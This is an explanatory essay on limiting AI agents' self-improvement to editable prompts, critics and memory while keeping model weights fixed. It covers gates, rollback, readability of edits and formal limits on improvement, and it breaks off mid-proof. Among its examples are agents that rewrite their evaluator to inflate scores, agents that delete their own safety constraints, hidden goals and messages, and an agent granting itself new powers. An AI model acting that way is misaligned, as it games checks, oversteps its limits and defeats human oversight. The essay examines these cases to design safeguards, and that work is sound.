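# Limiting AI agents' self-improvement to runtime policy instead of weight updates

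## What an agent can change about itself

An AI agent whose self-improvement is limited to runtime policy can revise its own instructions, checks and working rules, but not the weights of its language model. Designers adopt this restriction mainly because the revisions are readable text or code, which people can inspect and reverse. Its value depends on whether keeping the model fixed limits what the agent can become, and on whether people can find a bad change in time and undo it.

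A language model takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when software calls it in a loop. The software sends the model instructions and a task, the model answers with an action such as a search or an edit to a file, and the software carries out the action and includes the result in the text for the next call. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) count a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once.

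An agent consists of a trained model, called the base model, and the software around it, called the scaffold or, in many papers, the harness. The scaffold holds the prompts (standing instructions that go into the model's input), the memory (notes from earlier work) and the tools (programs that the model can call). Many scaffolds also contain a critic, which is a prompt, model or program that judges the agent's plans or outputs to guide its later behaviour. A goal procedure is the written rules or code that the agent uses to choose its next goal or subtask.

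One expression covers the behaviour of the whole assembly:

p_W(action | C, input)

This is the probability that the agent takes a given action. W stands for the weights, the numbers that the base model learned in training. C stands for the runtime policy, which is everything outside the weights that steers the agent and persists from one task to the next, including prompts, memory, critics, goal procedures, tools and workflow code. The input is the current task and what has happened so far in working on it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the agent as a pair of model parameters θ and scaffold Σ, while *Learning to Self-Evolve* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy π_θ(y | x, c) with a context c. Both divide the agent roughly as W and C do.

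Changing W usually means gradient descent. A single step is

W_new = W − η ∇_W L(W; B)

Here B is a small batch of examples with their right answers, and the loss L is a number that grows as the model gives those answers less probability. The gradient ∇_W L gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Subtracting a small multiple η of the gradient therefore moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning repeats this step on examples of one task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, puts the typical number of examples at thousands to hundreds of thousands.

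Changing C works because of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in its input without any change to its weights. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a written description of a task and, typically, 10 to 100 worked examples, then let it continue the text. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the model scored 81.5 out of 100 with no examples and 85.0 with several. Its weights were the same in both tests, so the gain came from the added text.

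How close that comes to altering the weights themselves is a mathematical question, and Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, answered it for a transformer block, the unit that language models stack many times over. A block consists of an attention layer A, which mixes in information from the surrounding text, followed by a small network whose first layer has weights W. For an input x with context C, the output of the block satisfies

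T_W(C, x) = T_{W+ΔW}(x), where ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Running the block with the context gives the same output as running it without the context and with its weights changed slightly, from W to W + ΔW. The computer never calculates or stores ΔW, which depends on the input x and no longer applies once the context is removed. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to later blocks and more realistic architectures, and checks it on simple regression tasks. The equivalence matters for the restriction because an unchanged W does not show that behaviour has stayed close to what it was.

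### A ticket in the wrong queue

A hypothetical agent illustrates the difference between the two kinds of change. It sorts an accounting software company's support tickets into four queues: Billing, Technical, Access and Security. One customer complains about a charge for a second user she never added, and mentions further down that her account shows a login from Lisbon, where she has never been. The agent assigns the ticket to Billing, and its critic approves the label. The ticket waits two days behind routine refunds before a clerk notices that someone has taken over the account.

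The agent receives the clerk's correction and the record of its steps, then proposes three edits. The first adds a line to its prompt.

```
BEFORE  Choose the queue that fits the customer's main complaint.

AFTER   Choose the queue that fits the customer's main complaint.
        If the customer reports a login, device or change they do
        not recognise, choose Security, whatever else they ask for.
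```

The scaffold puts this line into the model's input on every later call, which raises the probability p_W(Security | C, input) for tickets like the one that went wrong. The model may still fail to apply this line when the message is long. An addition to the critic, which checks each label before the ticket moves on, covers that case.

```
BEFORE  Reject the label if the queue is not one of the four.

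AFTER   Reject the label if the queue is not one of the four.
        Reject the label if the ticket reports a login, device or
        change the customer does not recognise and the queue is
        not Security.
```

Neither edit would have shortened the wait for a still unlabelled ticket. The agent proposes a new order of work in the goal procedure, which decides which ticket it opens next.

```
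BEFORE  1. Open the oldest unlabelled ticket.
        2. Label it and return to step 1.

AFTER   1. Search the unlabelled tickets for the words "login",
           "device" and "hacked". Open the oldest match.
        2. If there is no match, open the oldest unlabelled ticket.
        3. Label it and return to step 1.
```

An engineer could instead fine-tune the base model on the same failure. She pairs the ticket's text with the answer Security and uses the loss −ln p_W(Security | C, input). If the model gave Security a probability of 0.12, the loss is 2.12. A gradient step might raise the probability to 0.31 and lower the loss to 1.17, and further steps would lower it more. C does not change. The repair consists of tiny changes to a great many weights, none of which is labeled as concerning unfamiliar logins, and the engineer can learn how those changes affect other tickets only by running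 the model on them.

Text edits need that test too, because their effects are not fully predictable. Read literally, the new prompt line sends any customer who reports a change he does not recognise to Security, including one who writes that he does not recognise the app since the redesign. The advantage of text is that a reviewer can spot the loose word "change" by reading the line and delete it without altering anything else.

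A single ticket is also weak evidence for three permanent rules. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, warn that one failed run may mix a random error by the model with a persistent fault in the software, and that an agent cannot tell them apart by reflecting on that run alone. An agent that writes a rule after every failure ends up with a long, contradictory instruction file. The system in *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups failed runs by common cause before the agent proposes any changes. A more careful version of the ticket agent would wait for several misfiled break-ins, or search old tickets for them, before writing a rule.

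### The restriction stated exactly

The agent may propose changes to named parts of C. It may not change W, and it may not change the protected core, which normally comprises the permissions, the log and the gate. A gate is a test that a proposed change must pass before it takes effect, for instance a trial on held-out tasks, meaning test tasks that played no part in producing the change. If C′ is the agent's proposal at update t, then

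W_{t+1} = W_t, and C_{t+1} = C′ if the gate accepts C′, otherwise C_t

where C′ differs from C_t only in the parts that the designers have named as editable.

The ticket agent may rewrite its critic, which evaluates labels, but not the gate, which evaluates the rewrites. If the agent proposed a critic that approved every label, the gate could still catch the drop in quality by comparing the resulting labels with those of experienced clerks. An agent with access to the gate could remove that check too. *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents that extend themselves, notes that an agent that can change its evaluator can raise its score without improving the system. Shah and Kathrotia therefore keep grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's working area.

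How much an agent can change about itself without updating its weights depends on which parts its designers make editable. In *Learning to Self-Evolve*, Chen and colleagues make a single instruction field editable and keep the task description and output format fixed. In *Self-Harness*, the agent chooses among the parts of the scaffold declared editable, and records with each proposal the failure it addresses, the effect it expects and the regressions it risks. Shah and Kathrotia's framework makes far more editable: the code that manages the model's context, the control loop, the tool interface and the routines for checking work and recovering from errors. All these designs leave the weights fixed, but an agent that can rewrite its control loop has a much larger range of possible changes than one that can rewrite only a paragraph. In *Parthenon Law* (2026), which applies the approach to legal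 work, each learning step is saved as a version of the scaffold that a person can read, and if an edit is rejected, the previous version stays in force.

The restriction applies to the agent's own process of improvement, so it doesn't cover two kinds of weight change. An operator may replace the base model with a newer one, which pairs the old C with a different W. Developers may also train a model in advance to be good at revising itself. Chen and colleagues did this with a 4-billion-parameter model, rewarding each edit during training in proportion to the improvement it brought. At test time the weights stayed frozen and only the instructions changed, but the model had learned to write those changes through gradient steps.

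An agent with fixed weights may not learn at all. *Learning to Self-Evolve* describes the ordinary deployed model as one that applies the same policy however many problems it has solved and loses its experience when its context resets. Only the input to such an agent varies, while W and C stay the same. A ticket agent of this kind would be just as likely to misfile the next stolen-account ticket as the last one.

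Spending more computation on one task is different again. The ticket agent could draft a label, criticise it and reconsider five times, and on the fourth attempt it might notice the login from Lisbon. The label improves, but the agent retains nothing from the effort once the ticket closes. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls adaptation within a task intra-test-time evolution, and improvement that carries over to later tasks inter-test-time evolution. This distinction is separate from the one between text and weights, because some methods take gradient steps at test time to solve a single hard problem. Restarting the agent and giving it a new ticket shows whether C has changed, because yesterday's failure will affect how it handles the ticket only if C has changed.

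### From proofs to stored lessons

Programs that revise themselves are older than language models. A survey by Ren and colleagues describes EURISKO, a system from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules but depended on its user to prune the bad ones. In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who also co-wrote the survey, worked with colleagues on learners that could undo changes to their own policy by backtracking.

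*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) sets the most demanding standard for accepting a change. It describes a program that starts with some method of solving problems and a proof searcher. The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now yields more expected utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code alone includes the option of continuing to search, so a successful proof also shows that waiting for a better rewrite is not worth it. The machine then executes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Because no part of the code is protected, the machine relies on proof to keep the replacement sound. It must pass over every improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove from its axioms within its limits of time and memory. For a ticket agent, that would be nearly all of them, because it cannot derive its customers' behavior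 from axioms.

The systems of 2023 used trial and error instead of proof. In Shinn, Berman and colleagues' *Reflexion* (2023), one model acts, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model turns the score and the record of the attempt into a written lesson, which is stored in memory for the next try. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 consecutive trials. Without the lessons, progress stopped between the sixth and seventh trials. But the memory usually held only one to three lessons, and the agent used them to retry the same task, so *Reflexion* falls between extra effort on one task and a lasting change to C.

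*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and extends its own skills by writing and storing code. The agent used the language model GPT-4 only through prompts and had no access to its weights. A procedure called an automatic curriculum proposed each task based on what the agent owned and had already done. GPT-4 wrote a program for the task, and a second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the program had succeeded. Programs that passed went into a skill library for later use. The researchers then placed the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. With the library, it succeeded every time and needed an average of 19 rounds of prompting to make a diamond pickaxe. Without the library, it made the pickaxe in two of three attempts and needed 36 rounds. Three attempts per task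 is a small sample, but both versions used the same model, so the comparison isolates what the stored code contributed.

Such methods are now common, and the survey by Chen and colleagues describes self-refinement against a fixed outside evaluator as established in industry.

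## Arguments for leaving the weights fixed

Many designers leave the weights fixed for reasons unrelated to safety. Some use another company's model, which they can prompt but not train, as Voyager's designers did with GPT-4. Others could train the model but find it quicker to edit a file. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) compares fine-tuning with skills, which are packages of instructions, reference material and tools that an agent loads when a task needs them. A new skill takes effect at once, whereas fine-tuning takes hours or days, and one model can serve different customers with different skills. However, skills take up room in the model's input whenever they are loaded, and Roitman expects training to change behaviour more deeply.

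*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) ranks its levels of self-improvement by how permanent the changes are and how much computation they need, and more permanent changes need more computation. A design chosen to save money therefore looks the same from outside as one chosen for caution. When training becomes cheap, a company that left the weights fixed to save money has no reason to continue, and it may never have built a gate or a log. The safety case therefore needs reasons other than cost. It consists of six arguments, which vary considerably in strength.

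### Reading a change

Roitman puts Voyager at the safe end of self-improvement because people can inspect and reverse the code it stores. The argument is that an agent should improve itself through text because people can stop a harmful change only if they can see what it does. Comparing two versions of a text shows every altered line, while comparing two sets of weights shows billions of altered numbers with no stated meaning.

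But a line-by-line comparison shows what changed, and a reviewer needs to know what the change will do. If C′ is the edited runtime policy, she needs to know, for each input x that the agent will meet and each action a,

p_W(a | C′, x) − p_W(a | C, x)

This difference depends on W, which she cannot read. She has to guess what a competent reader of English would do with the new lines, and her guess is wrong wherever the model treats the words differently. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that small changes in wording can alter a model's performance considerably, and an algorithm that found effective prompts made of ordinary words that people could not make sense of.

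Their own experiment pulled reading and effect almost completely apart. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers before it does anything else. A continuous prompt skips the words and supplies such lists directly. Gradient descent finds the lists while the model's weights stay frozen, and people can then try to interpret each list by looking up the word whose own numbers are nearest. Khashabi and colleagues searched for a prompt p that made the following sum small:

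ℓ(p; D) + γ · dist(p, p_d)

Here ℓ is the loss on a task's data D, p_d is a text chosen in advance and unrelated to the task, and dist measures how far p is from that text. The constant γ, usually 0.01, sets how much the distance counts. The researchers used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, five classification tasks and 62 target texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences.

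On a test of sentiment in film reviews, the prompts translated back into the irrelevant texts with 98% overlap and still classified 91.9% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.4% for unconstrained prompts. Across the five tasks, the average relative loss of accuracy was between 0.6% and 2.3%. Larger models and longer prompts made this mismatch between a prompt's text and its function easier to produce.

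The experiment shows that fixing the weights does not guarantee readable changes. GPT-2's weights never changed, yet a person reading the words nearest to the prompt would have learned nothing about its effect. The experiment does not show that a plain English instruction can secretly mean its opposite, because an agent under the restriction writes actual words and the model receives exactly the numbers that belong to them. Designers who want readability have to require it explicitly, because an agent that stored lists of numbers in C would also obey the rule about weights, and reviewers would have nothing to read.

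A team can test reviewers of natural-language prompts directly by showing them an agent's proposed edits, asking which past cases will now come out differently, and comparing their answers with actual runs. A team that has not done this can still rely on its reviewers to catch obviously dangerous edits. Roitman reports, without giving figures, that in early experiments with agents that rewrite their own goals and code, some agents deleted their safety constraints to speed up execution. Comparing versions would reveal such a deletion immediately, whereas a similar loss inside the weights would appear only in behaviour. Reviewers are far more likely to notice a missing rule than a harmless-looking sentence that the model misinterprets.

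### Tracing a change to its cause

A text edit can also include the reason for the change. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* describes a Reflector Agent that examines the record of a failed task and identifies a root cause, such as a wrong date format in a request to another program. It then writes a short lesson, which the scaffold stores and retrieves when a similar task comes up, placing it before the model's input.

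To judge a change, a reviewer needs to know what it was meant to fix. A lesson written into the runtime policy refers to one failure, while a gradient step combines a batch of examples into small adjustments throughout the weights. By this argument, a designer who wants to know the reason for every change should keep the changes in text.

The stated cause is itself a model's output and may be wrong. If it is, the log preserves the error, and Shah and Kathrotia's warning about learning from single failures fully applies. Developers who train models can also keep records by logging which examples went into each training step, but they cannot easily remove one example's influence afterwards. An operator can delete a lesson, run the agent again and see what difference the lesson made.

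That advantage shrinks as the number of lessons grows. The scaffold retrieves lessons by similarity, so it may retrieve the lesson about dates in a task where the other program expects a different format. An operator who notices the odd behaviour must then find which of perhaps hundreds of lessons caused it, by repeatedly running the agent with different lessons removed.

*EvoAgent* (2026) describes an agent that learns about its user and handles doubtful diagnoses by separating what the user said from what the agent inferred. The agent adds facts the user states to the user's profile without asking for confirmation, but when it infers a correction from a pattern across conversations, it suggests the correction and applies it only after the user confirms it.

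### Restoring an earlier version

Some bad changes will pass every test. Operators will undo them sooner, and lose less, if they can return to an earlier state quickly and with little effort. Text makes this easier because it is simple to save in many versions. Roitman recommends keeping the skill library in a version-control system such as Git, which records the time and author of every addition, edit and deletion. Restoring an old version then takes no longer as the history grows.

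Weights are also files, though, so a developer can save a copy before training and reload it later. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so keeping hundreds of full copies is expensive but possible. Some fine-tuning methods also store their changes in a small separate file, called an adapter, which an operator can detach. Text is still cheaper to store, and an operator can more easily remove one change while keeping the later ones, but these are differences of degree.

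Storing skills as text doesn't guarantee that the right version still exists. *EvoAgent* keeps only one previous version of each skill, so if a bad edit on Monday is followed by a harmless one on Tuesday, the saved version on Wednesday is Monday's bad one. Roitman points out that a skill that passes a faulty test can influence the skills the agent writes next, and restoring the original file leaves those later skills in place. Restoring a file also can't undo an email or a refund that the agent has already sent.

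### Keeping trained values and refusals

Developers train models to refuse certain requests and respect certain limits. That training is stored in the weights, so an agent that updates its own weights can overwrite it. Roitman describes persistent self-modification, especially weight updates, as the mechanism by which an agent could in principle alter its values and objectives. He concludes that current production systems should treat weight-level self-modification as out of scope.

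He does not conclude that everything else is safe. The middle column of this table is an addition to his ranking.

| What the agent does | Do the weights change? | Roitman's risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses among stored skills | No | Low |
| Combines stored skills | No | Low |
| Writes new skills | No | Medium |
| Edits its own system prompt | No | High |
| Trains its own weights | Yes | Very high |
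| Redesigns its own graph of steps | Not necessarily | Very high |

These ratings are one author's judgement, not measurements, but they don't sort methods by whether they change text or weights. Roitman would keep both prompt self-editing and weight updates out of production. He wants new skills tested for safety and performance in an isolated environment, with no production data or outside services, and then approved by a human before they enter the permanent library. He would also limit the agent to tools that people have already approved. A customer-service agent that wrote itself a skill for sending bulk email would gain a power its designers never intended, without any change to its weights.

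Preserving safety training also doesn't guarantee that the model will keep refusing the same requests, because a refusal depends on the input, and C is part of the input. If the agent writes in its memory that the compliance team has approved all requests from a certain address, the model may comply with a request from there that it refused yesterday, even though its weights haven't changed. Dherin and colleagues show mathematically that, for a given input, added context can have the same effect as a change in the weights. Fixing W preserves the effects of training on the weights, but the agent's own notes can still determine how much that training influences its behaviour.

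There is a case for putting safety lessons into the weights instead. A model can overlook a written rule in a long input or follow a later instruction that contradicts it, and anyone who can edit the file that contains the rule can delete it. A disposition acquired in training is present on every call, whatever the file contains. If an agent narrowly avoids a serious mistake and records the lesson only in memory, the lesson lasts only until the next time that memory is tidied. The agents that deleted their own safety constraints give this worry some support.

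Training has a matching weakness, since nobody can read the weights to check what the model learned from its examples. Roitman divides work between prompts and fine-tuning according to whether people can state the rule in full. In his main example, a system that monitors patients' glucose levels, the safety check is a prompt because its rules are explicit, while a fine-tuned model does the numerical reasoning about thresholds. Software can enforce some explicit rules more firmly than either method. If the scaffold withholds the payment tool, the agent cannot pay anyone, however the model interprets its instructions. The case for training is stronger for judgements that software cannot enforce this way, such as whether a polite request is a cover for fraud.

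Limiting agents to runtime policy changes still allows operators to update the weights. Operators can collect the lessons that agents write, check them, and train them into the next base model, outside the agents' self-improvement loop. This is probably better than keeping every safety lesson in text that the agents may edit.

### Keeping the base model's skills

A neural network that learns a new task can lose its ability to do old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Because the same weights serve many skills, an agent that trains on its own failures, which are a narrow set of examples, may lose abilities that nobody thought to test. If the agent writes runtime instructions instead, deleting them restores the base model exactly.

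Roitman has a related concern about the Self-Taught Reasoner, a method that fine-tunes a model on its own written reasoning, using only the reasoning that led to right answers. He places the method at the high-risk end because it changes the weights, and asks for careful evaluation to check that the model is learning to reason better in general, not just adapting to its training problems.

A skill that survives in the weights is of little use if the agent stops using it. Roitman describes how a growing library collects redundant, conflicting and outdated skills, until searches return poorer matches and the agent picks an obsolete skill over a better one. He suggests running the agent regularly on a fixed set of tasks and reviewing recent additions when performance drops. Developers would detect forgetting after a round of training in the same way. They can also limit forgetting by, for example,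 mixing old examples with the new ones or confining the changes to an adapter. The argument that fixed weights prevent forgetting is sound but limited, because it is mostly about performance and fixing the weights doesn't reduce the testing that designers need to do.

### Capability in readable parts

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a broader argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), a post in favour of publishing what language models and agents can do. It runs as follows:

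1. Developers can reach a given level of capability with a larger model, or with a weaker model in a better scaffold.
2. In such a scaffold the model solves tasks that people understand and passes on its results in a form they can read, so they can follow what the system is doing and intervene.
3. Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while aiming at something else, is less likely when the model that developers optimise as a whole is simpler.
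4. At a fixed level of capability, relying on scaffolds is therefore safer than relying on larger models.

AutoGPT was an early program that let a language model pursue a goal step by step. Christiano added that agents like it take steps that a person would rate highly given the goal. Their designers do not have to define success as a number, which leaves less room for reward hacking. He thought such agents could become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared.

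The conclusion holds only at a fixed level of capability, and self-improvement is meant to raise that level. Christiano himself warned that if companies spend billions on larger models and only millions on agents, they could create an overhang, where small further investments in agents raise performance sharply. An agent that improves its own scaffold can make the same kind of gains, so its capability can rise while its weights stay fixed. Christiano was also hesitant about speeding up agent development for the sake of safety, although he tentatively guessed that the net effect would be good.

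The argument is weaker still when the agent redesigns its own scaffold. Christiano's point about deceptive alignment concerns interfaces "designed by humans rather than optimized", but an agent that rewrites its prompts and workflow to score better is optimising those interfaces. The more of C the agent may edit, the less the argument applies. *EvoAgent* stays closer to what Christiano had in mind, because the agent's memory and skills change but the review prompts and update rules that produce those changes do not.

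One commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* doubted that developers would keep building agents from parts that people can read. The commenter wrote that splitting tasks into sub-tasks hardly helped the models of the time, and that the quickest way to build capable agents was to train them end to end in complicated environments, which would make them hard to audit. Another replied that written reasoning and tool use already mattered, and expected their advantage over immediate answers to grow. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning on long tasks, and the models still write out reasoning before they act. A commenter on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* considered reinforcement learning on real-world tasks far more dangerous than on mathematical problems, and worried that it would soon become common.

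The case for fixed weights depends largely on whether a model can plan without writing the plan down. One participant in the exchange on Christiano's post argued that models of the current type cannot reliably connect even two facts internally. Another replied that these models answer most difficult questions correctly with no visible reasoning, and that they could learn to hide messages in ordinary text if training rewarded it. An agent that improves without changing its weights does not add that training pressure, but its base model may already have learned to hide messages.

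Christiano was not arguing for permanently fixed weights either. He wrote in his post that the easiest path to safety he could see was using readable agents to give feedback for reinforcement learning, which updates weights. A reply in the comments describes first improving performance through written reasoning and smaller tasks, then training the model to reproduce the result, because an agent confined to written reasoning would probably not stay competitive. Under this plan, people can examine a new capability before it is trained into the weights.

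*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) compares language agents with systems that learn a goal from rewards. In one of the paper's examples, designers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, but it learned to flip the red brick over. Designers can instead give a language agent the instruction in English, and its model contains enough knowledge about the world to distinguish stacking from flipping. The agent also stores its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences, so people can read what it is trying to do.

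Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quantify the benefit by adjusting Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk that people lose control of an artificial general intelligence. Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities to get about 10%: that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones (0.4), that some systems then meet inputs that make them seek power (0.65), that they permanently disempower humanity (0.4), and that this is an existential catastrophe (0.95). Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reduce the first three to 0.04, 0.325 and 0.04, which gives 0.05%. With milder reductions they get 1.9%. They describe the overall effect as about one order of magnitude, but their two examples cut the risk by factors of roughly 200 and 5. These figures illustrate how strongly they believe their argument and are not evidence for it.

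In 2024, Inchul Yum accepted that language agents are easier to align but saw this as a reason against using them, because malicious users would also find them easier to control. Kirk-Giannini replied in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that many of the harms Yum listed, such as wider surveillance, would come from general progress in AI with or without language agents. Yum's list also omitted a misalignment catastrophe, though reducing that risk is the main reason for the approach. A goal stored in plain text is still convenient for an attacker who gains access to the file.

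A reader's reply to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini asked how much of an agent's beliefs and desires text can capture, given that people plan with much knowledge they have never written down. The reader also asked what happens when the world changes and the model lacks a concept it needs. The agent may be too slow to compete if it has to wait for people to invent the concept, write about it and retrain the model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that language agents may struggle with tasks that call for know-how or experimentation. They suggest adding modules that learn narrow tasks by reinforcement, which would bring weight updates back into part of the system.

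Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's most direct argument for fixed weights concerns a model with hidden goals. To steer an agent over a long period, the model would have to carry its plan from one call to the next. Because the weights do not change while the agent operates, the model could store the plan only in the agent's memory, where people can read it. They add that the model has no information about the agent's architecture and is unaware that its answers drive an agent's actions.

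A self-improving agent undermines that last assumption, because a model must see a scaffold to revise it. Its input may include the workflow code, the record of past failures and the reasons the gate rejected earlier proposals. The claim about memory also has a gap, because the model doesn't need to store a plan that it can work out again on each call. If the weights are fixed, any goal that training left in them is present on every call, and the model can act on it when a suitable input arrives, without ever having written it down.

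## Formal results on what fixed weights guarantee

An agent that keeps revising its prompts and tools around a fixed model should eventually run out of improvements. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) prove a version of this in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, but their proof allows large changes before that point. A separate result from learning theory concerns whether a self-modifying agent's test results still predict its performance on new cases. The equivalence between added context and changed weights makes it harder to say what keeping the weights fixed holds constant.

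### A ceiling on quality and the room below it

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an agent that revises a draft in rounds. A score V gives each draft a quality between 0 and 1, and round t raises the expected score by at least a positive amount η_t. If z_0 is the first draft and z_T the draft after T rounds, then

V(z_0) + η_1 + η_2 + … + η_T ≤ E[V(z_T)] ≤ 1

where E stands for the average over chance. However many rounds the agent runs, its gains can add up to no more than 1 − V(z_0), so they must shrink towards zero. An agent whose first draft scores 0.6 has 0.4 left to gain, and at most 40 of its rounds can add 0.01 or more.

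The inequality limits the total gain but not when it occurs. An agent could gain almost nothing for 200 rounds, write a useful tool, and then gain 0.3 in a single round. A long period of little gain therefore doesn't prove that an agent has finished improving.

To bring in the weights, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues split the agent into W and C and add two assumptions:

1. Rewriting C can enlarge the set of changes that the agent is able to reach, even though W stays the same.
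2. No scaffold that the model can construct leads to a draft of higher quality than some value V*(W), which depends on the weights.

It follows that the agent levels off at or below V*(W), and only a change to the weights or the model's architecture can raise this ceiling. Until the agent levels off, the reachable set may keep growing. In the paper's example, a coding agent is stuck because one of its tests fails at random. It writes and keeps a script that isolates the test, and can then check repairs it couldn't check before. The ticket agent might likewise write a tool that compares each login with the customer's earlier ones, and start to catch stolen accounts whose owners haven't noticed the theft.

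Both assumptions are unproved, as the researchers stress. They checked the algebra with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, partly because they had drafted the paper with AI assistance and wanted to catch any derivations the AI had invented. Lean cannot check whether real agents satisfy the assumptions.

The first assumption is hard to doubt in a weak form, since an agent that cannot run code cannot do everything that an agent with that ability can. It is much harder to say how far an agent can extend its abilities with the tools it already has. The conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption. Scores cannot exceed 1, so some ceiling always exists, and the theorem is informative only when V*(W) is well below 1 on tasks that people care about. Nobody has measured V*(W). The score also covers only what its designers chose to measure, so an agent that has stopped getting better at sorting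 tickets may still be learning to do other things.

The ceiling fails if the scaffold can bring in abilities from outside the model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues discuss SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own fine-tuning data, and note that the ceiling does not apply to a scaffold that is allowed to change the weights. Restricting self-improvement to runtime policy rules that out. But tools are part of C, so an agent can still gain abilities its own weights don't contain by acquiring a tool for querying a stronger model. Designers who rely on the ceiling need a separate rule against acquiring such tools.

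The proof also needs a score with a maximum. If every round added at least 0.01, an agent that started at 0.6 would exceed the maximum of 1 by round 41. Sustained improvement is possible only on an open-ended measure, such as the number of transactions a program handles per second. The researchers expect a plateau on such measures too, partly because the remaining errors get harder to fix, but their argument for this is informal.

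Running several agents at once does not obviously get around the limit. Suppose that a program gives the same task to several workers with different scaffolds C_i and keeps the best answer. Its ceiling is then

V*_best = max_i V*(W, C_i)

which is simply the ceiling of the best worker. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had expected that the combination could do better, until their work in Lean turned up a counterexample. However, V* here is the best score that a worker can reach on any case, and says nothing about how many cases it handles well. If one worker sorts only English tickets correctly and another only Portuguese ones, both already have a ceiling of 1, yet choosing the better answer each time handles more tickets than either worker could alone. The equation therefore gives operators no reason to assume that extra workers add nothing.

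The program can keep the best answer only if it can recognise it. Otherwise, it can take a majority vote, which gets every task right only if fewer than half of the agents fail on each task. In a test with 30 agents built on two Claude models, a majority failed on 23 of 55 programming tasks, and every round included at least one task that all 30 failed. Agents that run on the same or closely related weights seem to fail on the same tasks, though a test of one company's models cannot show whether mixing models from different companies would help.

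### Why levelling off proves little

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also looked for the plateau in practice by giving a coding agent four rounds to repair each of 55 faults reported on GitHub. They measured how much each round after the first raised the best score so far. With Haiku, the weaker of the two Claude models, the average gain fell from 0.097 in the second round to 0.036 in the third and 0.033 in the fourth. With Sonnet, it fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029.

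The theorem predicts this shape, but the experiment's design would also produce it. The researchers point out that the averages include tasks the agent had already solved, which add zero, and that the tasks still unsolved in later rounds are the harder ones. The scaffold also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment could not show whether an agent extends its reach by rewriting its scaffold.

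Their second dataset consists of 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at their employer, OnCorps. A session is a series of commits (saved changes) less than four hours apart. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the amount of code changed fell as the session went on, and in a fitted model each commit is about 0.77 times the size of the one before. The same pattern appears, with a factor of 0.86, in 9,395 sessions from before the company's programmers used AI tools. Programmers were already making big changes first and polishing afterwards, so the sessions do not show that a fixed set of reachable changes causes the decline. The number of lines changed also does not measure quality.

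Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues specify, but have not run, an experiment that would separate the explanations. Researchers would keep the model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search the code, and one that can write new tools and keep them for later rounds. Each scaffold would get the same tasks and the full number of rounds, even after a success. The researchers would then count the tasks that the agent solves in at least one of k attempts. If the agent solves tasks with the richer scaffolds that it misses with the simpler ones in the same number of attempts, the result would support the first assumption. If the count stays flat, an audit of the model alone would miss nothing for those scaffolds.

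They do cite one finding that fits their account, from Xue and Yang (2026), in which models designed their own improvement procedure as they ran. A strong model did better this way than with ready-made procedures, while a medium-strength model did worse. How much an agent benefits from a freely editable scaffold may therefore depend heavily on W, even if W never changes.

### When test results stop carrying over

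An operator usually wants to know whether a version of the agent that passed its tests will also do well next month, which is a more modest question than how capable the agent can ultimately become. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, work out when test results still support that prediction if the agent modifies itself.

These results treat the agent as a learner that uses m examples to pick a rule from a set of rules, called a hypothesis class. For the ticket agent, a rule might decide whether each possible ticket belongs in Security, and a different prompt may give a different rule. The class's capacity measures how flexible it is. For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. If it can produce all eight patterns on some set of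 three tickets, but not all sixteen on any set of four, its VC dimension is 3. Too much flexibility is a problem because a class that can fit any answers will fit the examples whatever the correct rule is.

The guarantee in question is called PAC learnability, for "probably approximately correct". It means that, however the cases are distributed, enough examples let the learner find a rule whose error rate is within ε of the best in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. Let G contain every rule in every class that the agent could reach through changes that its own decision procedure would accept. Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if and only if

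VC(G) ≤ K for some finite number K

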